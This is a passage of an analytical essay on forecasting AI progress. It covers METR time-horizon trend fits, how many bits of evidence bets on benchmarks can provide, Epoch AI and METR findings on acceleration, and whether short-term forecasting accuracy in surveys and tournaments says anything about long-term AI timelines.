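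The post first said that METR used the more lenient standard. Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's simpler method comes closer to the strict one, and the author withdrew the claim. They still disagree about the numbers. For the newest system in the data, Kwa gave METR's 80% horizon as 42 minutes and the post's as about 5 minutes, while Barry's Bayesian analysis produces figures about twice METR's. Barry suspects the problem lies in the human completion times. A person had finished only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates, often poor ones. The post's method may treat errors in these estimates as real differences in difficulty. Bets on an 80% horizon should therefore name METR's published figure in the resolution rule.

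A bet that METR's 50% horizon would reach one month by the end of March 2028 would have distinguished fairly well between the exponential and quadratic curves. If the intervals in the table come from bell curves, the exponential fit gives this roughly a 5% chance and the quadratic about 80%. A yes would then be 4 bits of evidence for the quadratic, and a no would be a little over 2 bits for the exponential. But the saturating curve also predicts a no, and someone who made this bet in early 2026 would have had to wait two years for the result.

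### An S-curve with a low ceiling

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's horizons for 15 systems that were among the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. METR had said that if it fitted an S-curve, the inflection point would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

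They do not state the ceiling, but it is twice the horizon at the inflection, so it can be roughly estimated. According to figures posted by tdo, o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes. The curve was therefore at about 1 hour 40 minutes at the inflection in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 3 hours 20 minutes.

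Measured by mean squared error, the S-curve fits much better than METR's exponential, scoring 27 compared with 340. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 minutes and 18 minutes. But an error of 5 minutes is small for a system with a horizon of two hours and huge for GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. Measuring errors in minutes therefore lets a few recent systems determine the shape of the curve. METR measures errors in doublings, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves minimise different kinds of error. They also judged each curve on the data they had used to fit it, which favours flexible curves.

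Their other model gives a reason for expecting a plateau. It splits a system's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is the ability of the underlying language model, and "reasoning" is the ability added by training it to work through problems at length. Reasoning is zero for systems without that training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ scale the two parts. Each part follows its own S-curve; in the fitted model, base passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The mean squared error is 204 with two S-curves and 2,875 with two exponentials.

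Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies whose contributions multiply. If each technology follows an S-curve and the inflection points are evenly spaced, the product grows roughly exponentially, though at a slowing pace, until the last inflection point, and then levels off. A long exponential record is therefore compatible with a plateau if no new breakthrough arrives in time, so extending the trend line is not enough to rule one out. The theorem doesn't show that breakthroughs will stop, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to others. They say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they are not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They wanted to show that existing forecasts are fragile, and they asked people to compare the models with new data as it came in.

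New estimates soon exceeded the low ceiling of 3 hours 20 minutes. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, but METR had already published a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. That estimate alone was weak evidence, because its 95% interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66, as Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. The lower ends of both these intervals are well above the ceiling.

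The two-part model also did badly, as did METR's original trend. Ge and colleagues found that these two forecasts would agree until about July 2026. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, it would have been about 4 hours in February 2026 and 5 hours in April. Both figures are below METR's intervals for the systems released in those months. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives about 6 hours for February and 8 for April, which is much closer. The early 2026 results are therefore evidence that growth was faster than either forecast assumed, but it could still level off later.

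An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours is consistent with all of these measurements. As METR warns, the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so people can keep raising the ceiling. How much this should count against the S-curve view each time depends on how its supporters divided their probability among possible ceilings beforehand. Suppose someone thought that ceilings of 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 hours were equally likely. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 rules out the first. If the other three predicted it about as well as the exponential did, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 3 against her view as a whole, or 0.4 bits. The same result would be almost decisive against someone who had insisted on a ceiling of 3 hours. Someone who refuses to name a ceiling can't be proved wrong, because they haven't predicted anything.

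### How long a bet must run

The more precisely METR can measure a model's time horizon, the sooner a bet can distinguish between two growth models. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12.5, or 3.6 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so one standard error is about 0.93 doublings, and a measurement can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Cotra blames this imprecision on the benchmark being nearly saturated and having too few very long tasks, many of which have only estimates of how long they take humans.

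If two models make forecasts that are *d* doublings apart, and the standard error is *s* doublings, the expected evidence from one measurement is about

0.72 × (*d*/*s*)² bits.

This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread under both models. Because the gap is squared, a gap three times as large yields nine times as much evidence. The exponential and superexponential models in the illustration above both predict one doubling in the first 4.3 months, so they differ by only 0.03 doublings after 6 months. The gap grows to 0.3 doublings after 12 months and 2.2 after 24. The table converts these gaps, and those for the two S-curves, into expected evidence, using a standard error of 0.93 doublings.

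| Exponential compared with | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | Under 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits | 3.9 bits |
| S-curve, ceiling 100 hours | 0.01 bits | 0.12 bits | 2.5 bits |
| S-curve, ceiling 1,000 hours | Under 0.01 bits | Under 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |

A single two-year bet provides as much evidence for distinguishing the exponential model from the superexponential one as nearly 50 independent one-year bets. But even a two-year bet provides little evidence for or against an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

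A yes-or-no bet gives less evidence than the measured horizon. Suppose the bettors set the threshold midway between the two forecasts, measured in doublings. For a one-year bet, the threshold is about 39 hours. The chance of passing it is 43% under the exponential model and 57% under the superexponential model, so either outcome gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. For a two-year bet, the threshold is about 510 hours, and the probabilities are 12% and 88%. The expected evidence from the two-year bet is 2.2 bits, a little over half of what the full measurement would give.

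One such test has already happened. In November 2025 the longest horizon on record was about 5 hours, and a year later, by Faisal's account, the best public systems could complete tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the result falls between the exponential model's prediction of 35 hours and the superexponential model's 43. It favours the superexponential model by a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, which is practically no evidence. Yet someone betting on that model at a 39-hour threshold would have won, and could have cited the win as evidence that AI progress was superexponential.

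In practice the evidence is even weaker, because nobody knows the parameters exactly. The interval for the doubling time is 3.7 to 5.1 months, so the exponential model predicts between 4.7 and 6.5 doublings in two years. If this kind of uncertainty adds a further standard error of one doubling to each model's two-year forecast, the expected evidence falls from 3.9 bits to 1.8. A smaller acceleration also weakens the evidence. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the two models differ by only 0.8 doublings after two years, and the expected evidence is about half a bit even with exact parameters.

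Waiting longer helps only if METR can still measure the horizon, and METR called its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. In the illustration, the horizon passes that limit after about seven months under both the exponential and superexponential models, when their predictions are less than 0.1 doublings apart. A bet that began at 5 hours would therefore have saturated the benchmark long before the models diverged.

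METR has since added longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, the November 2026 update also includes more open-ended ones and shows some capabilities still on an exponential trajectory. But Kinniment and colleagues also say in the update's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The two-year forecasts in the illustration differ over tasks that take a person between six weeks and half a year. Each timed human attempt at such a task would take at least that long, so METR would have to rely mainly on estimates, and errors in those estimates would again make the result unclear.

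Changing the tasks can affect a bet. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems, and most of the new figures fell within the old intervals. This is reassuring about the broad trend, but the old intervals often spanned a factor of four or more, so a figure can stay inside its interval and still cross a bet's threshold. In March METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected earlier measurements.

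### Evidence that growth has sped up

Forecasters can look for acceleration in past data instead of waiting for the models to diverge. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, tested eight curves on four measures of capability: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. This test is fairer than the one Ge and colleagues used, because a flexible curve doesn't score better for matching the data it was fitted to.

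Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across these three, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest. The line for reasoning systems starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Epoch AI plotted the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so a steeper line there means exponential growth with a shorter doubling time. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not identify the exact form of growth. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so the test provides little evidence about S-curves.

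Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, where a system has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies have not trained their systems for such conditions, though Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems appeared. The three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers. The result of a bet on such a benchmark may therefore reflect an acceleration that has not happened elsewhere.

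A trend can also appear to accelerate even though none of its components does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies he tracks grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share increases, total growth approaches tenfold a year even if neither company speeds up. The acceleration then stops. Epoch AI's two lines imply that the record for the longest horizon similarly passed from a slow-growing group of systems to a fast-growing one, which bends the trend once but doesn't show that it will bend again.

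The latest evidence of a further acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up inside the company, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's overall estimate is a doubling of speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

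Progress was already fast in that comparison period. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. If both findings hold, the pace of progress has nearly doubled twice in under three years. A superexponential model predicts this pattern, but two changes are limited evidence, and they may have different causes. Epoch AI links the first to reasoning systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

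The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are handled, and including other companies' systems lowers it to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its systems may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' systems.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". The remaining data can be read in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast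 as before also fits the points quite well. thezvi notes that the estimate was already about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal systems.

A one-time speedup and a continuing acceleration lead to different forecasts for the next year. On the chart that dprkay redrew, the index has recently gained about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If the new speed persists, the index will gain another 29 points by late 2027. If the speed nearly doubles again, it will gain about 55. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro on its own, similar index is about 7 points wide, which gives a rough idea of the measurement error. A one-year bet on such an index could therefore be much more informative than a one-year bet on the time horizon in the earlier illustration, mainly because the acceleration METR reports is much larger than 10% per doubling. The bet would still require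 benchmarks that stay hard enough to measure another 55 points and data that include the unreleased systems.

Companies' records of their own work also have no fixed ceiling. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. In March, it was only 23% for tasks half as long. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's figures for the two lengths gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October, doubling every five months. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. It suggests the horizon for OpenAI's own research is much shorter than METR's but has been growing at a broadly similar rate. Naam interprets OpenAI's data less favourably because the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October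 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

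## Whether near-term accuracy shows whose long-term view is right

A growth formula gives a forecast for every date, so anyone can work out what next year's result implies about 2035. But a person may give a probability for next year's benchmark scores and a date for human-level AI without explaining how the two are connected. If she is right about the scores, people may take her date more seriously even though the connection is still unexplained.

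In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, notes that respondents to AI Digest's survey about 2025 had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. They were about right on benchmark scores, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, has a panel of AI experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it looks forward to finding the panel's most accurate members on questions such as coding scores "to see what they believe about other topics".

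The argument from track record has three premises:

1. A forecaster's short-term and long-term forecasts come from the same model of AI progress.
2. Accurate short-term forecasts are evidence for that model.
3. This evidence also supports what the model implies about dates decades away.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, where human-level AI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction.

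| Question | Figure before o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the median benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and the larger errors included both overestimates and underestimates. More than a third of participants gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the result. These ranges did so between 70% and 87% of the time on the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

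The companies earned almost twice what the median forecaster expected. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

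Two opposite errors produced the FrontierMath median, which looks like the survey's best forecast. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, when the previous record was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 before 2025 began. Epoch AI puts the median of the forecasts made before the announcement about 30 points below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards about 10 points above it. By the AI Futures Project's count, 138 people answered before the announcement and 275 after. The accuracy of the combined median therefore depended on the ratio of early to late answers.

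Epoch AI's reviewer says he was among those who overreacted. The benchmark was less than two months old when o3 arrived, so forecasters had one large jump to go on rather than a trend. The announcement also raised forecasts elsewhere in the survey, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* reports that answers after o3 were generally more bullish.

In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores on average than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their mean forecasting score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group (higher is better). Individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

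The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085 for the difference. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.09 for the short-timeline group to a lead of 0.24 for the other group. If each group had about 200 members, the observed gap is less than a tenth of the typical spread between individuals. Any support that the survey's accuracy gives to human-level AI arriving in 2030 therefore applies equally to later dates.

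Even a clear win for one group would have provided little evidence about timelines of several decades, because hardly anyone in the survey thought human-level AI was 30 or 40 years away. Half of the participants expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s.

Some people with short timelines ranked highly. At the AI Futures Project, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, and Kokotajlo was 8th among those who forecast before o3. These are the staff members who chose to publish their names with their forecasts, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. They overestimated progress on the questions that lowered their scores most, which were SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two. Cotra, who came third, wrote in a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had also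 overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### Agreeing on scores and disagreeing by decades

The survey's short-timeline group expected somewhat higher scores, but people with long timelines need not expect low ones. Epoch AI illustrates this with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2031 at the time of an earlier tweet that Epoch AI cites, while Erdil has argued publicly that it is several decades away. A crucial difference is how strongly each treats a high benchmark score as evidence of progress towards human-level AI.

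*AI Timelines*, a LessWrong discussion, shows how large such disagreements can be. Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. The median estimates of the time until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs were 40 years for Erdil, 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo.

A timeline of this kind adds the time until AI saturates the benchmarks to the time needed after that to do real jobs. Lifland has used this approach explicitly, estimating when AI will saturate RE-Bench and then adding time for the abilities that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose two forecasters both expect saturation in two years, but one adds two more years for the remaining abilities and the other adds 38, so their timelines are 4 and 40 years. If AI saturates the benchmark a year early and neither changes the second part, the timelines become 3 and 39 years. The forecasters still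 differ by 36 years, and the early result doesn't show which of them is right.

Early saturation may also change the second part. One forecaster may decide that AI will automate real jobs sooner too, because whatever sped up progress on the benchmark will speed up everything else. The other may decide that the benchmark was easier than it looked, as Barnett did after reading the MATH problems, and that more work remains than he had thought. The same result can then widen their disagreement, even though both predicted it equally well.

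*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, sets out this disagreement. Larsen, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Both sides accept that a single AI system might saturate even benchmarks advertised as tests of general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They argue that a system could resolve SWE-bench's programming issues better than any person and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* writers agree that there is an important gap between scores and usefulness, so the two sides disagree about how long it will take to close.

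The first premise of the track-record argument fails for such pairs, because their short-term forecasts come from a shared view about benchmarks, while their long-term forecasts come mostly from differing views about work.

Revenue is closer to what they disagree about, because customers pay for systems they find useful. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The survey's revenue result is some evidence that the gap between scores and usefulness is smaller than he suggests, since revenue grew faster than even a group with mostly short timelines had expected. But Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept that companies can earn a great deal by helping workers with parts of their jobs.

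### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test of the same argument, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 people between June and October 2022. They included experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. One purpose was to see whether people who were more accurate on short-term questions held particular views about threats to humanity over the rest of the century.

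Before the short-term questions were resolved, Avital Morris and the institute noticed that experts and superforecasters had made similar forecasts on many of them, although the two groups disagreed strongly about the dangers those questions were supposed to foreshadow. If worried and unworried people expect the same result in 2030, that result cannot show who is right about 2100. Months of discussion had also done little to narrow their disagreement on questions such as the chance of human extinction from AI.

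By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the groups had disagreed considerably about AI and that both had underestimated its progress. The likelihood ratios below follow from the institute's figures. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio for the experts | Bits |
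|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gold at the 2025 mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 1.9 |

On average, superforecasters gave these results a probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. The experts did better, but they would have bet against all four results at even odds. They gave the olympiad result 8.6%, close to the 8% forecast on which Christiano lost one bit to Yudkowsky.

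On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, but this made them more accurate only on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts in the two fields were different people, but perhaps specialists in a technology tend to expect more from it. If so, the AI experts' greater accuracy on AI may reflect this tendency as well as a better understanding of the field.

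Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is a problem for the second premise, that accuracy is evidence for a forecaster's model. "Nothing will change" is a very poor model of the next century, yet it scored better on these questions than individual experts and superforecasters. An accurate record supports a forecaster's model only if rival forecasters and simple rules like these made different predictions and did worse.

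Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend.

### Four results with one cause

If the four results were independent, multiplying the likelihood ratios in the table would give the correct combined ratio, about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, or 6 bits. Anyone who had thought the two groups' models equally likely would then be more than 98% sure that the experts' was better. But the results were not independent, because someone who learns that AI has done unexpectedly well on MATH should expect it to do well on MMLU too. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities would imply that they gave the whole set of results a chance of about 1 in 32,000, which they surely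 did not believe.

The participants' other forecasts suggest that their four low benchmark forecasts had a common cause. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these other forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year. Superforecasters expected 6% to 11%, and experts, here including people from other fields, expected 6% to 20%. For improvements in algorithms, Epoch AI's range was 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold a year, the superforecasters' was 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold, and the experts' was 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold. Anyone who expected spending and algorithms to advance this slowly would also expect low scores on every benchmark, so a single mistake could explain all four low forecasts.

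A simple illustration shows how much difference this makes. Suppose AI progress after 2022 could have been either fast or slow. Both groups agree that each of the four results has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 3% chance if it is slow. They differ only about how likely fast progress is. To match their average forecasts of 24.6% and 9.7%, the experts must give fast progress a 28% chance and the superforecasters about 9%. The probability that all four results occur is then

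0.28 × 0.8⁴ = 11.5% for the experts, and

0.087 × 0.8⁴ = 3.6% for the superforecasters,

ignoring the tiny chance that all four occur under slow progress. The likelihood ratio is 3.2, or 1.7 bits. The first result provides 1.3 of these and the second another 0.3. After that, both groups are nearly certain that progress is fast, and the last two results add almost nothing.

Another way to model the dependence gives a similar figure. Suppose that whenever AI is good enough to win olympiad gold, it also reaches the other three scores. The probability of all four results is then the probability of gold, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. That gives a ratio of 3.7, or 1.9 bits. Nobody asked the participants for the probability of all four results together, so the true ratio is unknown, but it is probably much nearer to 3 or 4 than to 65.

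The same caution applies to the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI observes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate closely with those on the other three benchmarks, possibly because a single underlying capability drives all five. Cotra builds this correlation into her forecasts for 2026. She predicts a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of the year, and her median forecast for any benchmark in the index that is far from saturation is the score that 169 implies. The index covered 37 benchmarks when she wrote, and someone who bet against her on ten of them would mostly be repeating one bet.

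### Later misses

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after 2022. In late 2025 the institute's expert panel forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A commenter noted that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15. Earlier, the top four systems had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Although GPT-5.2 led by only a few problems, it reached the panel's 2030 forecast about five years early.

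The next spring the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the increase that the median forecasters expected by the end of the year had therefore happened with more than seven months left.

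Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives another example. In the summer of 2026, top human forecasters and AI forecasting systems gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI then solved one. Some researchers who spoke to the blog's author were not alarmed. They said that events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and that because AI abilities advance together, the misses from 2022 to 2026 might amount to "one big correlated failure". They expect forecasters to do better once this run of surprises ends.

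That reasonably explains the four results from the 2022 tournament, because the participants made all those forecasts within a few months. It explains the later misses less well. Forecasters in late 2025 knew about the olympiad gold medals and had three more years of data, so they could have corrected the earlier mistake. Their misses are therefore partly new evidence.

The forecasts have not always been too low, however. The AI Digest forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, analysed an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI and found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. A list of famous misses also leaves out accurate forecasts, which tend to be forgotten.

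Comparing the surveys supports people with short timelines more than the comparison within AI Digest's survey did. AI Digest's participants, with a median date of 2030, were about right on benchmarks. The expert panel's benchmark forecasts have been too low. Its median member gives an 80% chance that AI will outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. But the comparison is loose, because the two groups forecast different benchmarks in different years. Cotra's forecast for METR's 50% time horizon in 2026 also proved too low, although she had ranked third in the 2025 survey.

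AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and its organisers cannot score it until the year is over.

### Does accuracy carry over?

The institute also used the 2022 tournament to check whether participants who had been more accurate on the 38 short-term questions held different views about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term views are credible.

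Someone who trusts benchmark forecasts can reply that most of these questions were unrelated to AI. A participant could score well by correctly predicting that no one would use a nuclear weapon and that hydrogen would stay expensive, but there is no reason this should show whether she is right about AI in 2100. A null result across mixed topics therefore does not establish that the AI questions were uninformative.

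The reply has some merit, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that accuracy on the four AI results had a correlation of 0.5 with concern about AI risk, and that accuracy on the other 34 questions had none. If every question counts equally and accuracy on one question is unrelated to accuracy on another, the overall correlation is about 0.16. With 169 participants, that would barely stand out from chance. But people who did well on one AI question probably did well on the others. If the four AI scores were perfectly correlated, the overall correlation would be about 0.28, which would be hard to miss. The tournament's overall scores could therefore easily have hidden a weak connection between AI accuracy and views on AI risk, but probably not a very strong one. Correlating accuracy on the AI questions alone with views about AI would be a fairer test.

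The experts made more accurate short-term forecasts about AI than the superforecasters did, and they also expected more from AI in the long term. They gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the superforecasters gave it 1%. This gives some support to the experts' long-term view, but the comparison covers only two groups, which also differ in training and forecasting method.

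Even if accuracy on AI questions supports a model of AI progress, the third premise requires that support to hold over decades. Researchers have mostly tested forecasters over much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That lead is impressive, but it is only about eight months. In the Metaculus tournament, Coefficient Giving found no strong evidence that forecasts for about two years ahead were less accurate than those for under a year. Astral Codex Ten identifies just one encouraging study of forecasts over 25 years.

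Some researchers rely on track records anyway because they have little other evidence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers superforecasters' estimates of the probability that biotechnology will cause a catastrophe this century to specialists' higher ones. This is partly because superforecasters had done better than academics at estimating, several years ahead, the range within which the effects of development programmes would fall. The paper calls this evidence "scant" and "a far cry" from forecasting catastrophes over a century. Weak evidence may still deserve some weight when the alternative is an arbitrary choice. But the superforecasters' later results on AI show that a good record in one field can be a poor guide to another.

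Forecasters' errors on AI may come partly from their usual method. According to Astral Codex Ten, good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for present circumstances, which usually beats reasoning from a grand theory. On AI, the grand theory that more computing power reliably produces more capable systems may have done better. Whether it continues to do better depends on how long the theory holds, which can't be determined from the forecasters' past scores.

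A forecaster can also be accurate about one kind of AI task and inaccurate about another. In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would and would not be able to do by the end of the year, and she scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had progressed much faster in mathematics than she had forecast. AI systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's olympiad, and she judged that AI had also met, at least in spirit, a harder condition about publishing research, to which she had given only a 20% chance. Progress in logistics roughly matched her forecasts, and she had not heard of any wedding that AI had organised from start to finish. She cautions that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A forecaster who did well on the mathematics questions would have shown some understanding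 of how AI improves at problems with checkable answers, but predicting when all remote work will be automated also requires understanding how AI improves at tasks such as organising a wedding.

The tournament's next large group of questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030. The institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view long-term risks differently from those who did not.

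## Which questions would separate the rival views

Many of the 2022 tournament's questions had little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed two measures that can help people planning a new bet choose a better question. Both start with an outcome too distant to bet on, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a nearer event that might be a clue to it. The value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects to change her belief about the later outcome once she learns whether the nearer event happened. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much learning this should narrow the gap between two forecasters' beliefs about the later outcome.

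### Value of information

Call the later outcome *U* and the nearer event *C*, and write P(*U*|*C*) for the probability of *U* if *C* happens. The institute measures a change of belief from an old probability *p* to a new one *q* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is:

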